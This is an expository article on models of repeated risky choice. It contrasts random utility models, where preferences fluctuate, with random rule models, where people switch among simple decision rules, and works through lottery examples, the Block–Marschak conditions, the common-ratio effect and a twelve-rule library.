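# Random utility models and random rule models of repeated risky choice

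## Repeated choices, choice frequencies and the two kinds of model

People who face the same choice between two gambles several times often choose differently from one time to the next. Economists and psychologists call this stochastic choice and have recorded it since the middle of the twentieth century. Two kinds of model are meant to explain how often a person picks each gamble. In a random utility model, choices vary because the person's preferences change from occasion to occasion, while in a random rule model they vary because the person switches among simple rules, such as taking the gamble whose worst result is better.

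### Lotteries, menus and frequencies

A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts of money with stated probabilities. A ticket that pays 10 dollars if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails is a lottery. A guaranteed 5 dollars is also a lottery, because it is paid with probability 1. A menu is the set of options in one choice problem. Most experiments use menus of two lotteries. The table describes three lotteries, with amounts in dollars.

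| Lottery | What it pays | Expected value | Expected utility, if utility is the square root of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 for sure | 5 | 2.24 |
| L2 | 12 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 7.2 | 2.08 |
| L3 | 20 with probability 0.1, otherwise 2 | 3.8 | 1.72 |

The expected value of a lottery is the average of its amounts, each weighted by its probability. For L3 that is 0.1 × 20 plus 0.9 × 2, or 3.8. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose L2 from any menu that included it, and L1 from the menu of L1 and L3. Many people still prefer the certain 5 to L2, and the usual explanation, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is that people maximise expected utility. On this theory, a person first converts each amount of money into a utility, a number for how much that amount is worth to them, and then averages the utilities instead of the dollar amounts. The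 last column of the table does this with the square root, a function that rises more slowly as the amount grows. L1 now has a higher expected utility than L2, so a person with this utility function is risk-averse. Someone with a straight-line utility function chooses by expected value, and someone whose function gets steeper is risk-seeking.

Some comparisons do not depend on the shape of the utility function, as long as the person prefers more money to less. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower than the other's, and is higher for some amount. For example, raising the probability of the 12 dollars in L2 from 0.6 to 0.7 produces a lottery that dominates L2. None of L1, L2 and L3 dominates another. For example, L1 gives a better chance of at least 5 dollars, while L2 gives a better chance of at least 12.

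A person who chooses from the menu of L1 and L2 four times and picks L2 three times has a choice frequency of 0.75 for L2. Researchers use this frequency to estimate an underlying choice probability, but the estimate is rough when there are few repetitions. If the true probability is 0.5, there is a 62.5% chance that four repetitions will produce a frequency of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher. With twenty repetitions, that chance falls to about 4%.

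### Early evidence of switching

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) contains one of the first records of switching, though the experiment was designed to plot the utility of money for real people. Moscati recounts the details in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The participants were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each received a dollar at the start of every session. The experimenters displayed a poker-dice hand and named a prize. A player who accepted the bet rolled five dice, won the prize if the roll beat the hand, and lost 5 cents if it did not. Players knew the odds and received the same offers repeatedly.

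Mosteller and Nogee repeated the bets deliberately. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had pointed out that someone who compares the same two lights more than once will sometimes call one brighter and sometimes the other. Mosteller and Nogee expected players' choices about bets to vary in the same way, so they counted a player as indifferent to a bet if he or she accepted it half the time.

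*Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) reprints the results for one player and one hand. The paper describes the bet as an even chance, but the hand on the original graph is two fives, two twos and a one, which 2,586 of the 7,776 possible rolls beat, or about one in three. With 5 cents at stake, a prize of about 10 cents makes that bet fair. A player with one fixed utility function would refuse the bet at every prize below some threshold and accept it at every prize above, so the share of acceptances would jump from zero to one. The actual share climbs gradually as the prize grows. Indifference cannot explain this gradual rise, because a player who is indifferent at one prize would prefer to accept at any larger one.

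Mosteller and Nogee's sessions ran from February to May 1949, long enough for a person's circumstances to change. The same doubt applies to one of the standard data sets for comparing expected utility with its rivals, which comes from Hey and Orme (1994), *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*. In that study, people made the same 100 choices between pairs of lotteries on two occasions. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, notes that the two rounds were days apart, so something relevant to the decision might have changed in between. But he also points to four experiments in which the repetitions came only minutes apart, with no change in wealth or anything else that obviously mattered, and people still switched their choices a good deal.

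Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants the same questions three times, spaced well apart and without warning that they would recur. Ninety percent of participants changed an answer at least once, but this figure doesn't measure how often they switched. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, provide a better measure of that rate. In their first experiment, 155 people worked through 47 pairs of lotteries four times each, with amounts from a loss of £1 to a gain of £5 and one choice paid out for real at the end. Any two answers by the same person to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. An earlier experiment by John Hey, with a larger set of similar lotteries, found 89.8% agreement, but that figure compares only neighbouring rounds.

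A person who chose their favoured lottery about 89% of the time would show agreement of about 81%, if that probability were the same for every pair and each choice were independent. But agreement was higher for pairs whose expected values were further apart, so the probability varied between pairs.

Spicer and colleagues had suspected that some of the inconsistency came from shuffling the order of the questions between rounds, as most experiments do. They repeated some rounds in the same order and some in a different one, and the order made no difference to consistency. However, people became more consistent as the experiment went on. This is a problem for treating a choice frequency as an estimate of one constant probability, because the choice probabilities were not quite the same in early and late repetitions.

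### The two models

In a random utility model, a person has a definite preference at each moment and acts on it without error, but that preference varies. Each time the person faces a menu, the model draws a utility function at random from a fixed probability distribution, and the person chooses the lottery that this function ranks highest. Someone whose caution fluctuates might have a roughly square-root utility function on one occasion and choose L1 over L2, then have a nearly linear one an hour later and choose L2. If 40% of draws favour L1, it has a choice probability of 0.4. On the usual interpretation, as Agranov and Ortoleva describe it, the utility function changes with mood, information, social situation and similar factors. The distribution does not depend on the menu, so the same mixture of cautious and bold preferences underlies every choice the person makes. A common variant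 keeps one core utility function and adds a fresh random error to the value of each lottery.

In a random rule model, the person applies one simple deterministic rule from a short list on each occasion, and need not have a utility function. Of the three example lotteries, the rule "take the option whose worst outcome is highest" picks L1, which never pays less than 5 dollars. "Take the option whose best outcome is highest" picks L3, which can pay 20 dollars, and "take the option with the highest expected value" picks L2. The choice frequencies reflect how often the person uses each rule. This may depend on the menu, so a person might look at worst outcomes when they differ a lot and ignore them when they are nearly equal. Gurney's (1972) doctoral thesis in psychology, *A Hierarchic Random Utility Model for Wagers*, already treated choice among three wagers as drawing one of six decision rules,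 including expected value. As its title indicates, the name "random utility" has at times covered both kinds of model.

Neither model, in this form, allows for people who vary their answers on purpose.

### Variation within a person and between people

Choices can also vary across a sample because its members have different preferences. According to Moscati, Mosteller and Nogee also found that the Harvard students tended to be risk-averse and the guardsmen risk-seeking. Pooled data mix these differences between people with the variation in each person's own choices.

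Suppose 100 people choose between L1 and L2, and 60 of them take L2. Perhaps 60 people always prefer L2 and 40 always prefer L1, or perhaps all 100 are alike and each takes L2 with probability 0.6 every time they choose. The pooled frequency is 0.6 in both cases, so even a sample of 10,000 people would not distinguish them, but asking each person twice would. Nobody would switch if preferences were fixed, whereas 48% would switch if everyone took L2 with probability 0.6 (0.6 × 0.4, counted once for each order). Many mixtures of the two cases are also possible, and only repeated choices by the same individual can separate them.

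Pooling choices across people makes random utility harder to test. If each person has one fixed preference but preferences differ between people, the pooled frequencies still fit a random utility model, with its distribution of preferences describing the group. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, observe that much applied work on discrete choice reads the model this way, as an account of a group whose members choose deterministically. A good fit to pooled frequencies is therefore no evidence that any single person's preferences fluctuate. It is also poor evidence against rules, because a 60/40 split could come from 60 people who always follow one rule and 40 who always follow another.

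The difference is harmless when only the total matters, as when a shop wants to know how many of tomorrow's customers will buy insurance. Even then, Hey (1999) argues in *Comparing Theories*, it is usually better to work out how many people there are of each type. A single representative person who chooses without error must take one lottery or the other, so a forecast based on that person predicts that the whole group will make the same choice.

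### Why the choice of model matters

Suppose a person chooses L1 over L2 half the time, and the prize in L2 then rises from 12 dollars to 13. A random utility model and a random rule model fit the original frequency equally well but predict different frequencies for the new menu. Under the random utility model, the person should choose L2 slightly more often if their distribution includes preferences that only narrowly favoured L1, because the larger prize should reverse some of them. Under a random rule model in which the person alternates between the worst-outcome rule and the expected-value rule, each rule selects the same lottery as before, because L2's worst outcome is still zero and its expected value is still higher than L1's. The frequency therefore stays at one half unless the person also changes how often they use each rule.

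In *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, Wilcox (2008) compared five ways of modelling the randomness in choices between two lotteries. He concluded that, for prediction, the choice of randomness model may matter far more than the choice between expected utility and a rival theory such as rank-dependent utility, which lets people distort probabilities.

The choice of noise model also affects what researchers infer about a person's attitude to risk. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, point out that many supposed violations of expected utility are violations under some assumptions about noise but compatible with the theory under others. Wilcox's paper on risk aversion describes a related problem. Suppose two people choose between 100 dollars for sure and an even chance of 50 or 150. For a mildly cautious person,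 whose utility is twice the square root of the amount, the sure option is better by 0.68. For a much more cautious person, whose utility is minus one divided by the amount, it is better by only 0.003, because all the utilities on that scale are tiny. If random error of the same size is added to both, the more cautious person takes the safe option only about half the time, less often than the mildly cautious person does. Wilcox's remedy is to divide each difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst amounts on the menu.

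Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, warn against treating a person's most frequent answer as their real preference and the rest as noise. They suggest that people work from an imprecise mental picture of the amounts on offer, and that this imprecision makes their choices erratic and also makes them look risk-averse. If that is right, the most frequent answer is itself biased, and averaging over repeated choices does not remove the bias.

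The two models also have different implications for advice. If preferences fluctuate, a person who chooses L1 half the time gets what they want each time, and an adviser has no obvious reason to overrule either choice. If the person is following rules, the choices are weaker evidence of what they want. Someone using the worst-outcome rule would take 5 dollars for sure over a 99% chance of 500, and few people who had used the rule on L1 and L2 would endorse that choice. Using a crude rule is reasonable when thinking takes effort and the stakes are small, but the resulting choices may not reveal how much the person values money or fears risk.

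A good fit by a random utility model also does not establish that someone is choosing rationally. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who acts as a staunch republican or as a socialist with equal probability every time a question arises. A random utility model with two utility functions describes this politician perfectly, yet most people would call the behaviour inconsistent. A person whose caution varies a little from hour to hour is a much milder case. Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure of rationality allows for this difference, since it gives the highest score to some random utility models and the lowest to others, depending on how well the utility functions in the mixture cohere.

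## The random utility view: choices drawn from a distribution of preferences

The politician who acts as a republican or a socialist at random fits a random utility model because the utility functions in the mixture can disagree to any extent. Let X be a finite set of lotteries, and let p(a,A) be the probability that a person picks lottery a from menu A. On each occasion the model draws a state ω from a probability distribution that is the same for every menu, and each lottery x has utility u(x,ω) in that state. The person picks the lottery on the menu with the highest utility, so p(a,A) is the probability that u(a,ω) exceeds the utility of every other lottery in A. McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, add the usual condition that two lotteries tie with probability zero.

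### From utility functions to rankings

Only the order of the utilities affects the choice. With finitely many lotteries and no ties, the model is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. The probability of each ranking is the total probability of the states that produce it. Conversely, any distribution over rankings of n lotteries gives a random utility model in which the top lottery in the drawn ranking has a utility of n, the next has n − 1, and so on down to 1. Three lotteries have six possible rankings, so the model reduces to six probabilities that sum to 1, while five lotteries have 120 rankings.

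If utility is the amount of money raised to some power k, a person with k = 0.5 ranks the three example lotteries L1, L2, L3 from best to worst. The ranking is L2, L1, L3 with k = 1 and L3, L2, L1 with k = 4. A person whose k takes these values on 50%, 30% and 20% of occasions chooses L1, L2 and L3 from the full menu with those probabilities. From the menu of L1 and L2, the person chooses each half the time, because they choose L2 when k = 4 and L3 is unavailable.

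Thurstone's law of comparative judgement (1927) modelled varying judgements by assuming that the sensations people compare are normally distributed. Block and Marschak took a more general view in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959, printed in 1960). According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), they introduced the name "random utility models" and showed that in many cases these models are equivalent to random rankings.

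### Regularity and the triangle inequality

If a ranking puts a above everything else in a large menu, it also puts a above everything else in any smaller menu taken from it that contains a. Every draw that leads the person to choose a from the large menu would therefore lead to the same choice from the small one, so p(a,A) ≥ p(a,B) whenever B contains A. This property is called regularity. Adding L3 to a menu of L1 and L2, for example, can make either of the original lotteries less likely to be chosen, but not more likely.

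The triangle inequality applies only to choices between two options. It is p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) ≤ 2, where p(a,b) is the probability of choosing a from the menu of a and b. No ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a, because that would be circular, so each ranking satisfies at most two of these three conditions. Averaging over rankings gives the inequality.

Regularity alone also implies the triangle inequality. Under regularity, the probabilities of the three opposite choices, p(b,a), p(c,b) and p(a,c), are each at least as large as the probability of choosing the same lottery from the menu of three. These menu probabilities sum to 1, so the opposite choices sum to at least 1, and p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) therefore sum to at most 2. The triangle inequality does not imply regularity, because someone who chooses evenly from every pair but always takes a from the menu of three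 satisfies the inequality and violates regularity.

Choices can satisfy the triangle inequality and still look intransitive. In *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, Border (2007) considers the case where p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) all equal the same number. A random utility model can produce these frequencies exactly when that number is from 1/3 to 2/3. At 2/3, the person draws the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b equally often, and so usually chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. Among 26 people in lottery experiments, Ok and Tserenjigmid found 4 whose majority choices formed a cycle but still fitted a random utility model.

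### The Block–Marschak sums

Regularity compares two menus at a time, and with more than three options this misses some of what random utility implies. Block and Marschak found a stronger set of conditions. For each menu A and each lottery a in it, take every menu B that contains A, including A itself, and require

Σ (−1)^|B∖A| p(a,B) ≥ 0,

where |B∖A| is the number of lotteries in B but not in A. The terms enter with a plus sign when that number is even and a minus sign when it is odd. As Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*, explains, under random utility this sum equals the probability of a particular kind of ranking: everything outside A comes above a, and a comes above the rest of A. The alternating signs start from the occasions on which a beats the rest of A, remove those on which it also beats something outside, and correct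 for double counting. A probability cannot be negative, so the condition is necessary.

Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that this condition is also sufficient, so if every sum is non-negative, some distribution over rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities. A later proof by Samuel Fiorini, which *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) presents as a diagram, makes the reason easier to see. Each ranking is a route from the full set of lotteries to the empty set, with the top-ranked lottery removed first, then the next, until none remain. The sum for a in A is the amount of probability that leaves A when a is removed. The total entering each intermediate menu always equals the total leaving it, so if no amount is negative, the probability can be divided among complete routes. The amount on each route is the probability of the corresponding ranking.

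With three options a, b and c, the sums for the full menu are just choice probabilities, which are never negative. The sum for a in the menu of a and b is p(a,{a,b}) − p(a,{a,b,c}), so requiring it to be non-negative is regularity. For the menu containing only a, the sum is 1 − p(a,{a,b}) − p(a,{a,c}) + p(a,{a,b,c}). Because the probabilities in each menu add to 1, this equals

[p(b,{a,b}) − p(b,{a,b,c})] + [p(c,{a,c}) − p(c,{a,b,c})],

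and regularity makes both brackets non-negative. So with three options regularity is enough. Each regularity gap is also the probability of one ranking, as the example of the person with a fluctuating k illustrates.

| Ranking, best first | Gap that equals its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L3 | L2 from {L2, L3}, minus L2 from all three | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| L1, L3, L2 | L3 from {L2, L3}, minus L3 from all three | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
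| L2, L1, L3 | L1 from {L1, L3}, minus L1 from all three | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| L2, L3, L1 | L3 from {L1, L3}, minus L3 from all three | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| L3, L1, L2 | L1 from {L1, L2}, minus L1 from all three | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| L3, L2, L1 | L2 from {L1, L2}, minus L2 from all three | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

With a fourth option d, regularity is too weak to guarantee that choices fit a random utility model. Suppose a person picks a half the time from {a,b}, half the time from {a,b,c} and half the time from {a,b,d}, but only a quarter of the time from all four. These choices satisfy regularity, but no distribution of preferences can produce them. If a beats b half the time, and beats both b and c half the time, then a must beat c whenever it beats b. The same holds for d, so a should be chosen from all four options half the time. The Block–Marschak sum for a in {a,b} is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 =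 −0.25, and a random utility model requires this sum to be nonnegative.

Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities from every menu. These are hard to collect in an experiment, since five lotteries already make 26 menus of two or more. Most studies use only pairs, and with pairs alone, as Turansick notes, the Block–Marschak sums provide no test of random utility. In 1990, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter supplied a condition that works for any collection of menus. For any finite list of choices, such as "a from {a,b}", with repeats allowed, the probabilities of the listed choices must not add up to more than the largest number of them consistent with a single ranking. For the list "a over b, b over c, c over a", that number is 2, and the condition becomes the triangle inequality.

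The condition is necessary because a random utility model's probabilities are averages over rankings, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a one-paragraph geometric proof that it is also sufficient. The frequencies that random utility allows form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the choices of single rankings. Any point outside the solid lies on the wrong side of some face, and that face corresponds to a list for which the condition fails. For pairs drawn from up to five options, the triangle inequalities describe the whole solid. For larger sets, a manageable description of the pairwise case appears unattainable, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, though Border points out that a linear programme can check any given set of frequencies.

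### Noise around one utility, or a varying attitude to risk

None of these theorems uses the fact that the options are lotteries. Applied work adds that structure in two ways. One is to give the person a single fixed utility U for each lottery, usually its expected utility, and to add a fresh, independent error to each lottery's value at every choice. With the most common error distribution this gives logit noise, and the probability of choosing a over b is

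1 / (1 + e^(−s[U(a) − U(b)])),

where a larger s means less noise. The other way is random expected utility, in which there are no errors and the utility function for money itself varies, as with the fluctuating k above. Both are random utility models, because each draw produces a ranking. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, stress that with independent noise the drawn preferences themselves violate expected utility with probability one, even when U is an expected utility.

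Either method also works with other theories of value. The most widely used is cumulative prospect theory, which replaces the utility of wealth with a value function for gains and losses. This function flattens as amounts grow in either direction and is steeper for losses than for gains. The theory also distorts probabilities with a weighting function w. For a lottery with only gains, the weight on each amount is w(chance of that amount or more) minus w(chance of strictly more). For example, the value of L3 is w(0.1) times the value of 20 dollars plus (1 − w(0.1)) times the value of 2 dollars.

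Prospect theory counts as a utility model here because it assigns each lottery a value that doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. With the typical parameters from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the values of L1, L2 and L3 are 4.12, 4.22 and 4.10. These are so close that a small change in the parameters would reorder them. Drawing the parameters at random, or adding independent noise to the values, gives a random utility model.

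Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in 2018 that with logit noise, greater risk aversion need not make the safer option more likely to be chosen. Wilcox's choice between a sure 100 dollars and an even chance of 50 or 150 was one such case, and the table shows it at more levels of risk aversion. The table uses s = 1 and the utility function x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At r = 1, utility is logarithmic.

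| Risk aversion r | Utility advantage of the sure 100 | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 50% |

As r increases, the probability of choosing the sure 100 rises and then falls, because the shrinking of the utility scale eventually outweighs the greater dislike of the gamble. An economist who sees the sure 100 chosen 66% of the time can't tell from this menu whether r is 0.5 or about 0.07, which is close to indifference towards risk. Random expected utility avoids this problem. Because the gamble also averages 100, every draw of r above zero favours the sure amount, so shifting a person's draws upwards never makes them less likely to choose it.

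Logit noise also implies that people sometimes choose dominated lotteries. Offered a 60% or a 70% chance of 12 dollars, someone with square-root utility and s = 1 would take the worse one 41% of the time. A larger s lowers that figure but also makes the person's other choices less variable. Butler and colleagues note that models of this kind predict many more dominated choices than experiments usually find. Random expected utility predicts none, which is too strict, since a single careless click contradicts it.

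Butler and colleagues also tested whether each bet carries its own independent error. Their 138 participants repeatedly compared a risky bet (a 25% chance of £40) and a safer bet (a 90% or 65% chance of £10) with the same two sets of alternatives. If the errors were independent, the same bet should be noisier against both sets. Instead, the risky bet seemed noisier against sure amounts, and the safer bet seemed noisier against small chances of £60. Varying risk aversion can explain this reversal. When two options are similarly risky, a change in risk aversion moves their values together and rarely changes which is better.

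### The common-ratio effect

The two approaches also differ on the common-ratio version of the Allais paradox, a challenge to expected utility. Cutting the chances of winning in L1 and L2 to a quarter gives a choice between a 25% chance of 5 dollars and a 15% chance of 12 dollars. Both expected utilities also fall to a quarter, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers L1 to L2 must also prefer the 25% chance of 5 dollars. But many people choose the safe option in the first choice and the 15% chance of 12 dollars in the second.

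Under random expected utility, this reasoning applies to each draw separately, so the two choice frequencies must be equal. Under logit noise, the utility gap shrinks to a quarter while the noise stays the same, so choices move closer to an even split. With square-root utility and s = 10, a person picks L1 83% of the time and the scaled-down L1 only 60% of the time. An expected utility maximiser with logit noise would therefore produce a fall in the frequency that would refute random expected utility.

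Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts a common-ratio effect only if the more popular option changes. That can't happen for a single person with expected utility and logit noise. A survey they cite found evidence consistent with the effect in 78% of 143 studies. On the stricter test, 41% of those studies show the effect and 7% show the reverse. A newer experiment with a wider range of amounts and probabilities found 10% in each direction, so the effect depends a good deal on which lotteries the experimenter picks.

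Pooling choices across people weakens this evidence. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe option by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer the risky one by 20, all with logit noise and s = 1. The group picks the safe option 53% of the time at first, and 38% after all chances of winning fall to a quarter of their original values. The majority choice flips even though everyone maximises expected utility with noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that pooled choices are informative only to the extent that people share preferences.

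The common-ratio effect challenges expected utility, with or without randomness, but random utility models in general can accommodate it. The two menus have no lottery in common, so a distribution over rankings can match any pair of choice frequencies. Prospect theory also predicts the direction of the change. With the 1992 parameters, L1 and L2 have nearly equal values, but their scaled-down versions are worth 1.20 and 2.02, respectively.

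### The case for random utility

The general model is appealing because it doesn't assume a particular theory of risk, a particular shape for the noise, or independence between the values of different lotteries. McCausland and colleagues describe what it does assume as a consistency principle: the distribution of preferences doesn't depend on which menu the person faces. A poor fit by a logit model, or by any other specific version, is therefore not evidence against random utility in general.

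Yet this one assumption makes the model easy to refute. McCausland and Marley found that when choice probabilities for five options are drawn at random, in a wide range of ways, they very rarely satisfy all the Block–Marschak inequalities. Falmagne's theorem also means that a single failed inequality rules out every random utility model, and that if all the inequalities hold, there is no further condition to meet.

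The inequalities also hold for an average of choosers who each satisfy them. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) includes a short proof that the sums for a mixture of two choosers are the weighted averages of their separate sums. If the same group faces every menu and its pooled frequencies give a negative sum, at least one member must violate random utility.

If each choice reflects a true preference, choice frequencies also provide information about welfare, because they show how often one option is better for a person than another. Someone deciding whether to withdraw L3 from sale could learn that it is the customer's favourite on 20% of occasions, and that L2 is second best on all of those occasions.

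### Different preferences, same frequencies

Even perfect data on every menu may not reveal the distribution of preferences. Peter Fishburn gave an example in 1998, which Turansick reproduces. One person ranks four options a-b-c-d half the time and b-a-d-c the other half. Another ranks them a-b-d-c half the time and b-a-c-d the other half. The two people share no ranking, but their choice frequencies are identical in every menu.

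Suppose two people choose among four lotteries. Lotteries a and b are a safe and a risky lottery with large prizes, and c and d are a safe and a risky lottery with small prizes. Both people always prefer a and b to c and d. The first person is cautious about all prizes on some days and bold about all of them on others. The second is cautious about large prizes exactly when they are bold about small ones. A choice reveals the preference between c and d only when the menu contains neither a nor b, so choice frequencies show how often a person is cautious about large prizes and how often about small ones, but not whether they are cautious about both at the same time.

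With three or fewer options, the distribution is unique (see the table of regularity gaps). With four or more, it is never unique if every ranking has positive probability. Turansick's exact condition, which generalises Fishburn's example, is that uniqueness fails when two rankings in the mixture have the same top group of options but order the options differently both within that group and below it. This ambiguity does not affect predictions of choices from menus of the same options, because all the candidate distributions give the same predictions. It does affect conclusions that depend on which preferences occur together, such as whether one cautious disposition explains a person's choices at high and low stakes.

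Restricting the preferences can restore uniqueness. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in *Random expected utility* (2006) that if every draw is an expected utility function, choice probabilities over all menus of lotteries determine the distribution. This works because an experimenter can vary a lottery's probabilities continuously. If utility is scaled so that winning nothing is worth 0 and winning 12 dollars is worth 1, a person takes 5 dollars for sure over a chance t of 12 dollars whenever the utility of 5 dollars exceeds t. How often the person does so at each t therefore gives the distribution of that utility. With more prizes, Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) uses small shifts of probability among all the prizes to recover the distribution of every weighted sum of their utilities, which determines their joint distribution.

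The uniqueness result relies on an assumption that the common-ratio evidence puts in doubt, and Lin's other results suggest that this assumption is hard to relax. The distribution is still unique in Gul's model of disappointment aversion, which adds a single parameter for how much a person minds a result below the lottery's overall value. Uniqueness fails for the broader class of betweenness preferences, which keep expected utility's straight indifference curves but let them fan out. In weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight as well as a utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but may not be with four or more.

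## The random rule view: choices drawn from a set of simple rules

A random rule model starts from a fixed list of rules. We know which lottery each rule picks from a given menu, so the only unknown is how often people use each rule. In a random utility model, a researcher has to infer the preferences from choice frequencies, and with four or more options, several distributions of preferences may fit those frequencies equally well.

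### From limited computation to random rules

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who calculates everything, with a chooser who has limited information and computing power. Simon saw no evidence that people carry out the calculations of classical theory in real choices of any complexity, and he proposed simpler procedures. For example, someone selling a house might decide that 15,000 dollars is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out how much better 25,000 would be than 16,000. People might also consider only some of their options. The paper also includes the worst-outcome rule, which needs no information about probabilities, though Simon called it the "max-min rule" and counted it among the classical concepts of rationality.

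Simon left open when people use each simplification. *Similarity and decision-making under risk* (Rubinstein, 1988) described a procedure in which the feature that decides the choice depends on the lotteries offered. It applies to two lotteries that each offer one prize with some probability. If the probabilities seem similar but the prizes do not, the person chooses the lottery with the larger prize. If the prizes seem similar but the probabilities do not, the person chooses the one with the better chance of winning. When both differ noticeably, the person needs some other criterion.

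This can explain the common-ratio effect. Chances of 25% and 15% may seem alike, so the person takes the lottery with the 12-dollar prize. A certainty and a 60% chance do not seem alike, and neither do 5 and 12 dollars, so the person uses some other criterion and may well take the certain 5. Rubinstein (2003) made a similar case in *“Economics and Psychology”?* about choices between earlier and later payments, where a procedure based on similarity explained the answers better than a modified discount function did.

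Simon and Rubinstein did not attach probabilities to the use of each procedure, but Gurney's 1972 thesis did, with its random draw from six rules. In *A Random Rule Model* (2026), the economist Avner Seror lets these probabilities change with the menu and proves that, under certain conditions, they can be recovered from choice frequencies.

### The rule library

Seror's library contains twelve rules. None has a parameter to estimate, so a rule's recommendation depends only on the amounts, the probabilities and, for two of the rules, which lottery is on the left. The table shows their recommendations for two menus, with L1 on the left in both. L1 pays 5 dollars for sure, L2 pays 12 dollars with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and L3 pays 20 dollars with probability 0.1 and otherwise 2 dollars.

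| Rule | Which lottery it picks | L1 or L2 | L1 or L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | The one with the higher lowest amount | L1 | L1 |
| Best outcome | The one with the higher highest amount | L2 | L3 |
| Midrange | The one with the higher midpoint between lowest and highest amounts | L2 | L3 |
| Modal outcome | The one with the higher most likely amount | L2 | L1 |
| Salience | The winner of the most striking comparison of amounts | L1 | L3 |
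| Second salience | The winner of the next most striking comparison | L2 | L1 |
| Regret | The one with the better distribution of regret | L2 | none |
| Median regret | The one with the lower median regret | L2 | L1 |
| Disappointment | The one with the smaller worst drop below its most likely amount | L1 | none |
| Second disappointment | The same, using the second-worst drop | L1 | none |
| Always left | The one on the left | L1 | L1 |
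| Always right | The one on the right | L2 | L3 |

The four rules for extreme and modal outcomes each reduce a lottery to one number. For L1 that number is always 5. For L2 it is 0 under one rule, 6 under another and 12 under the other two. The modal-outcome rule uses probabilities only to find the likeliest amount, so L2's value is 12 dollars whether its chance of winning is 51% or 99%.

The salience rules come from salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published in 2012. In that theory, large contrasts between the options' payoffs attract attention and get extra weight in the decision. Seror's rules keep only the comparison of contrasts. The contrast between two amounts x and y is

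|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + 1).

The salience rule compares the lowest and highest amounts of one lottery with those of the other, finds the pair with the greatest contrast, and picks the lottery with the larger amount in that pair. Between L1 and L2, the contrast of 5 with 0 is 5/6, or 0.83, and the contrast of 5 with 12 is 7/18, or 0.39, so the rule picks L1. Between L1 and L3, the contrast of 5 with 2 is 0.38 and that of 5 with 20 is 0.58, so the rule picks L3. Someone who always used this rule would look cautious when choosing between L1 and L2 but adventurous when choosing between L1 and L3.

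The 1 in the denominator makes the rule sensitive to the unit of money, which Seror acknowledges as a limitation. If a researcher records the same amounts in hundreds of dollars, the contrast between 5 and 0 becomes 0.048 and that between 5 and 12 becomes 0.060, so the rule picks L2 instead.

The regret rules follow Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's 1982 regret theory, in which people anticipate how they will feel if the rejected option turns out better. The rules treat the two lotteries as independent and measure regret, for each combination of results, by how much more the other lottery would have paid. Someone who takes L1 misses out on 7 dollars with probability 0.6, when L2 pays 12, and otherwise regrets nothing. Someone who takes L2 misses out on 5 dollars with probability 0.4. Regret is less likely and smaller with L2. If regrets count as negative amounts, L2's regret distribution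 first-order stochastically dominates L1's, so the regret rule picks L2.

When the menu contains L1 and L3, choosing L1 means a 10% chance of missing out on 15 dollars, and choosing L3 means a 90% chance of missing out on 3 dollars. Neither regret distribution dominates the other, so the regret rule does not determine a choice. The median-regret rule selects L1 because its median regret is 0 dollars, compared with 3 dollars for L3.

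In the theories of David Bell and Faruk Gul, disappointment comes from comparing a lottery's result with what that lottery might have been expected to pay. Seror's version compares the result with the lottery's most likely amount. L2 most often pays 12, so a result of 0 is a disappointment, with a size of 12/13, or 0.92, under the contrast formula. L1 cannot disappoint, so both disappointment rules pick it over L2. L3 cannot disappoint either, because its most likely amount is also its lowest, so the rules don't choose between L1 and L3. The second disappointment rule uses the same amount as the first when a lottery has only one amount below its most likely one, so the two rules differ only on menus with more complicated lotteries.

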